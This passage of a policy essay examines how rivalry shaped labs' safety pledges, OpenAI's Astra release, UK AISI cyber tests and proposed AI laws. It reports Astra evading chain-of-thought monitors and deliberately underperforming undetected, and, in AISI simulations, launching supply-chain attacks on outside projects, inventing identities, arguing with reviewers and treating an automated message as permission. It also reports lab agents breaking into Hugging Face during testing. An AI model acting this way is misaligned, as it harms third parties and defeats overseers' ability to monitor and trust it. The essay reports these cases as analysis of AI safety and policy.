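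Anthropic has changed its position more. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

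The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other labs from a more ambitious list that it recommends for the whole industry. The policy argues that if careful labs paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet.

An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay a model, depending on its position in the race. If it is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If all its leading competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor invents a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but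 won't necessarily delay.

This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the case where the example predicts that safeguards will fail. That is a fair description of 2026, when the labs were rarely more than a few months apart. The two commitments to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research, so a model that excelled only at hacking wouldn't trigger them.

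Anthropic also strengthened some promises. It now publishes regular risk reports and seeks outside reviews of them. Since April, the trust that helps oversee the company has been able to request such a review and must approve the reviewers. In July, however, Anthropic narrowed one check, and it must now show the complete reports to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance. More disclosure is an improvement, but unlike a promise to stop, it relies on somebody else to act on what the reports disclose.

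The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says that the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether other labs adopt similar ones. The reasoning, which resembles Anthropic's, is that some precautions do society little good if only one lab takes them.

Anthropic's dropped pledge is the clearest case of rivalry weakening a safeguard, because the company gave competition as a reason. Anthropic withdrew a promise but did not remove a filter. There is no public evidence that it has since released a model that the old policy would have stopped, but this is hard to settle because the old policy had no simple test for hacking ability.

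### Why OpenAI delayed Astra

OpenAI said on 7 August that it would slow work on Astra, a model it wanted to sell, until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It had stopped some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

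The breach best explains the pause in training. OpenAI used the pause to isolate its training systems and expand its monitoring, two areas where the breach had exposed weaknesses. It told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. That is probably true of the release delay, which followed from a written rule about Astra's abilities. Fear of the government may also have contributed, since Washington had already held back GPT-5.6 in June.

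OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra is a sign of caution. The threshold concerns attacks on hardened targets, and OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating because Irregular found that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened ones. Instead, OpenAI relied on tests by its own experts, in which it says Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. A skeptic could reply that the rating also helps OpenAI sell hacking ability to testers.

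Other facts look more like signs of haste. Only 27 days passed between the public warning and the release. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI says it takes this trend seriously, and it extended stronger monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools, at significant cost. The model it then released can still sometimes evade that monitoring.

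The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies this, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

OpenAI's records could show how much competition mattered. The most useful details would be the original launch date, which would give the true length of the delay, and the pass marks for the safety tests, including when OpenAI set them. Caution is the better explanation if OpenAI fixed the marks in advance and held Astra back until it passed, but competition is more likely if the marks changed as the launch approached.

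### What the British tests found

AISI tested Astra before the release with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, and published the results on 28 September. It gave the model a cybersecurity evaluation in a simulation that also contained open-source projects outside the task. In 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack on one of these projects, slipping malicious code into software that other people would install. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

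Astra invented identities to submit the code, and in some runs it argued against reviewers who had correctly identified the problem. It often asked for permission first, but the only reply it could get was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that no human had written the message.

For the ten scenarios most likely to cause this behaviour, AISI then stated more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (about 8%). Clearer instructions therefore help a great deal, but a testing firm could hardly accept an agent that attacks outsiders that often in difficult jobs.

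These results reverse the order in OpenAI's honeypot test, where Sol went after forbidden systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. One possible reason is that OpenAI modelled its test on the Hugging Face breach, so its training may have removed that behaviour without removing related ones. Another is that AISI counted completed attacks, and a weaker model may have tried more often than it succeeded. AISI warns that Astra may have acted differently because it recognised the simulation.

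Ordinary users get Astra with its filters on, so the rates don't describe the public product. They are more relevant to Daybreak Blue customers, who also work without those filters. OpenAI's monitoring for unauthorised actions should still catch some attacks by these customers. It isn't clear whether OpenAI knew AISI's results when it released Astra. If it did, its reasons for going ahead would be among the best evidence of how it weighs an outside warning against a launch date.

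In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. AISI modeled it on a company network that had been through a security design review. Designers of such exercises usually plant a route for the attacker to find, but AISI planted none. Both GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra found a way in and completed the attack. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that AISI disabled the safeguards for these tests too, so the results measure the models' ability to attack and don't test the safeguards. The results suggest that OpenAI's Critical rating is right, and they make any weakness in the filters more serious.

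### Why Anthropic slowed down

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it follows people's intentions and values. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei also said that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

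In the simple example, no lab would delay on its own. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest competitor, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead. But the delay may have harmed Anthropic less than that. Shares in the company, which had gone public earlier that month, rose by about 7% when trading opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially after a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, but it gives no sign that investors punished the company for slowing down.

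Commenters on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another pointed out that moving so many researchers is disruptive regardless of the schedule.

The second commenter also explained why a lab that takes the danger seriously might slow down but not stop. Suppose its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of going well if their lab stays in front, and a 60% chance if another lab takes the lead. They would expect stopping alone to lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. The arithmetic is correct, but the leaders of every lab can believe this about their own lab, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

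Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, but it followed a year in which Claude models broke into real organisations during tests. Shortly before the share sale, Anthropic said it had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If that part concerned automated research, the delay may have been less voluntary than it looks.

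Anthropic also faced pressure from critics and staff. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and days earlier a coalition had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Anonymous employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, but they have access to unreleased models.

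Regulation probably explains the pause on releases better than the delay in training. The June directive showed that a single weakness in a filter could take a product off the market for weeks. After that, a lab had a commercial reason to fix its filters before a launch, much like the fine in the example. No rule required Anthropic to delay training. Caution seems the most likely reason for the delay, with some influence from critics, staff and the hope of swaying a new Congress that would also arrive in January.

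Better evidence should come in January. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress. An extension because it missed a standard it had set beforehand would be hard to explain as publicity. If it starts on schedule without saying what improved, the commenters' suspicion will look more justified. Records of how Anthropic used its computers in the meantime would also help, and the outside evaluators now working inside the company could check them.

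Pausing general release also only partly addresses the staff's fears. Anthropic can still use an unreleased model itself, and it told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

The labs have matched each other fastest on access for vetted testers. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber while it was still holding Astra back, and competition for these customers is the obvious explanation. Whether the launch made anyone less safe depends on how often malicious users obtain approved accounts, and neither lab seems to publish that figure.

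### Rules that would bind every lab

In June Amodei had called for mandatory tests of the risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The November plan goes further and would require labs to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and give evaluators the same access as employees. It would also limit how fast labs can use AI to build better AI, by making them wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one.

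The wait is easier for a lab to accept when its competitors must wait too, because each lab then keeps its place. A lab that waits 90 days while its competitors carry on can lose its whole lead. Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days on its own, less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to impose.

Members of Congress had put forward three main proposals by early December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in ways that matter to the two labs in the example:

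- Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so labs could still compete on how little they do.
- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab released an advanced model. This resembles the present "voluntary" system, but with a basis in law.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the labs and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

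The liability rule in the draft SAFE AI Act most resembles the change that turned a gain of 10 into a loss of 20 in the example. It would suit the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone, but it would do less about a criminal who deliberately uses a model to attack. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. By then, on AISI's figures, open-weight models would have caught up with today's best closed ones.

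International efforts are weaker or less certain. On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common limits, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign, so a lab that took it seriously would have stricter safeguards than some of its competitors.

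The European Union has more power, because it can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December over their escaped agents. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers the labs' internal tests. If they are right, the fines would apply to the labs' products but not to the worst known incidents, which happened in testing.

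David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is using the law to hold back its competitors. The charge has some merit. An audit that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a lab making $20 billion, but a fifth of the revenue of a start-up making $100 million. A compulsory wait would also make it harder to overtake the leading lab, which is often Anthropic.

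Anthropic's lobbying has also drawn criticism. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that a draft bill the company had circulated was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put existing ideas into legal language and left out some ideas the company wants passed. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that by circulating a bill, a company tells Congress what it would accept.

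The reply to Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is that the rules would fall mainly on the few labs that can build the most dangerous models, including Anthropic. Anthropic says in its scaling policy that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, and the text of a bill would show whether it means this. A law with a high revenue threshold, liability for the largest labs and no limit on stricter state laws would be hard to explain as regulatory capture. The charge would be more convincing if Anthropic opposed those provisions.

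Even a fair American law wouldn't bind Chinese labs such as Moonshot. If those labs kept their present pace while each new American model arrived 90 days later, a four-month lag would shrink to about one month, and defenders would lose most of the time they have to fix flaws. Amodei's September plan therefore also called for coordination with China and continued export controls. Making labs liable for their agents' own break-ins has less of this drawback, because a lab could often avoid liability by isolating its tests properly, without withholding a model from defenders who need it.
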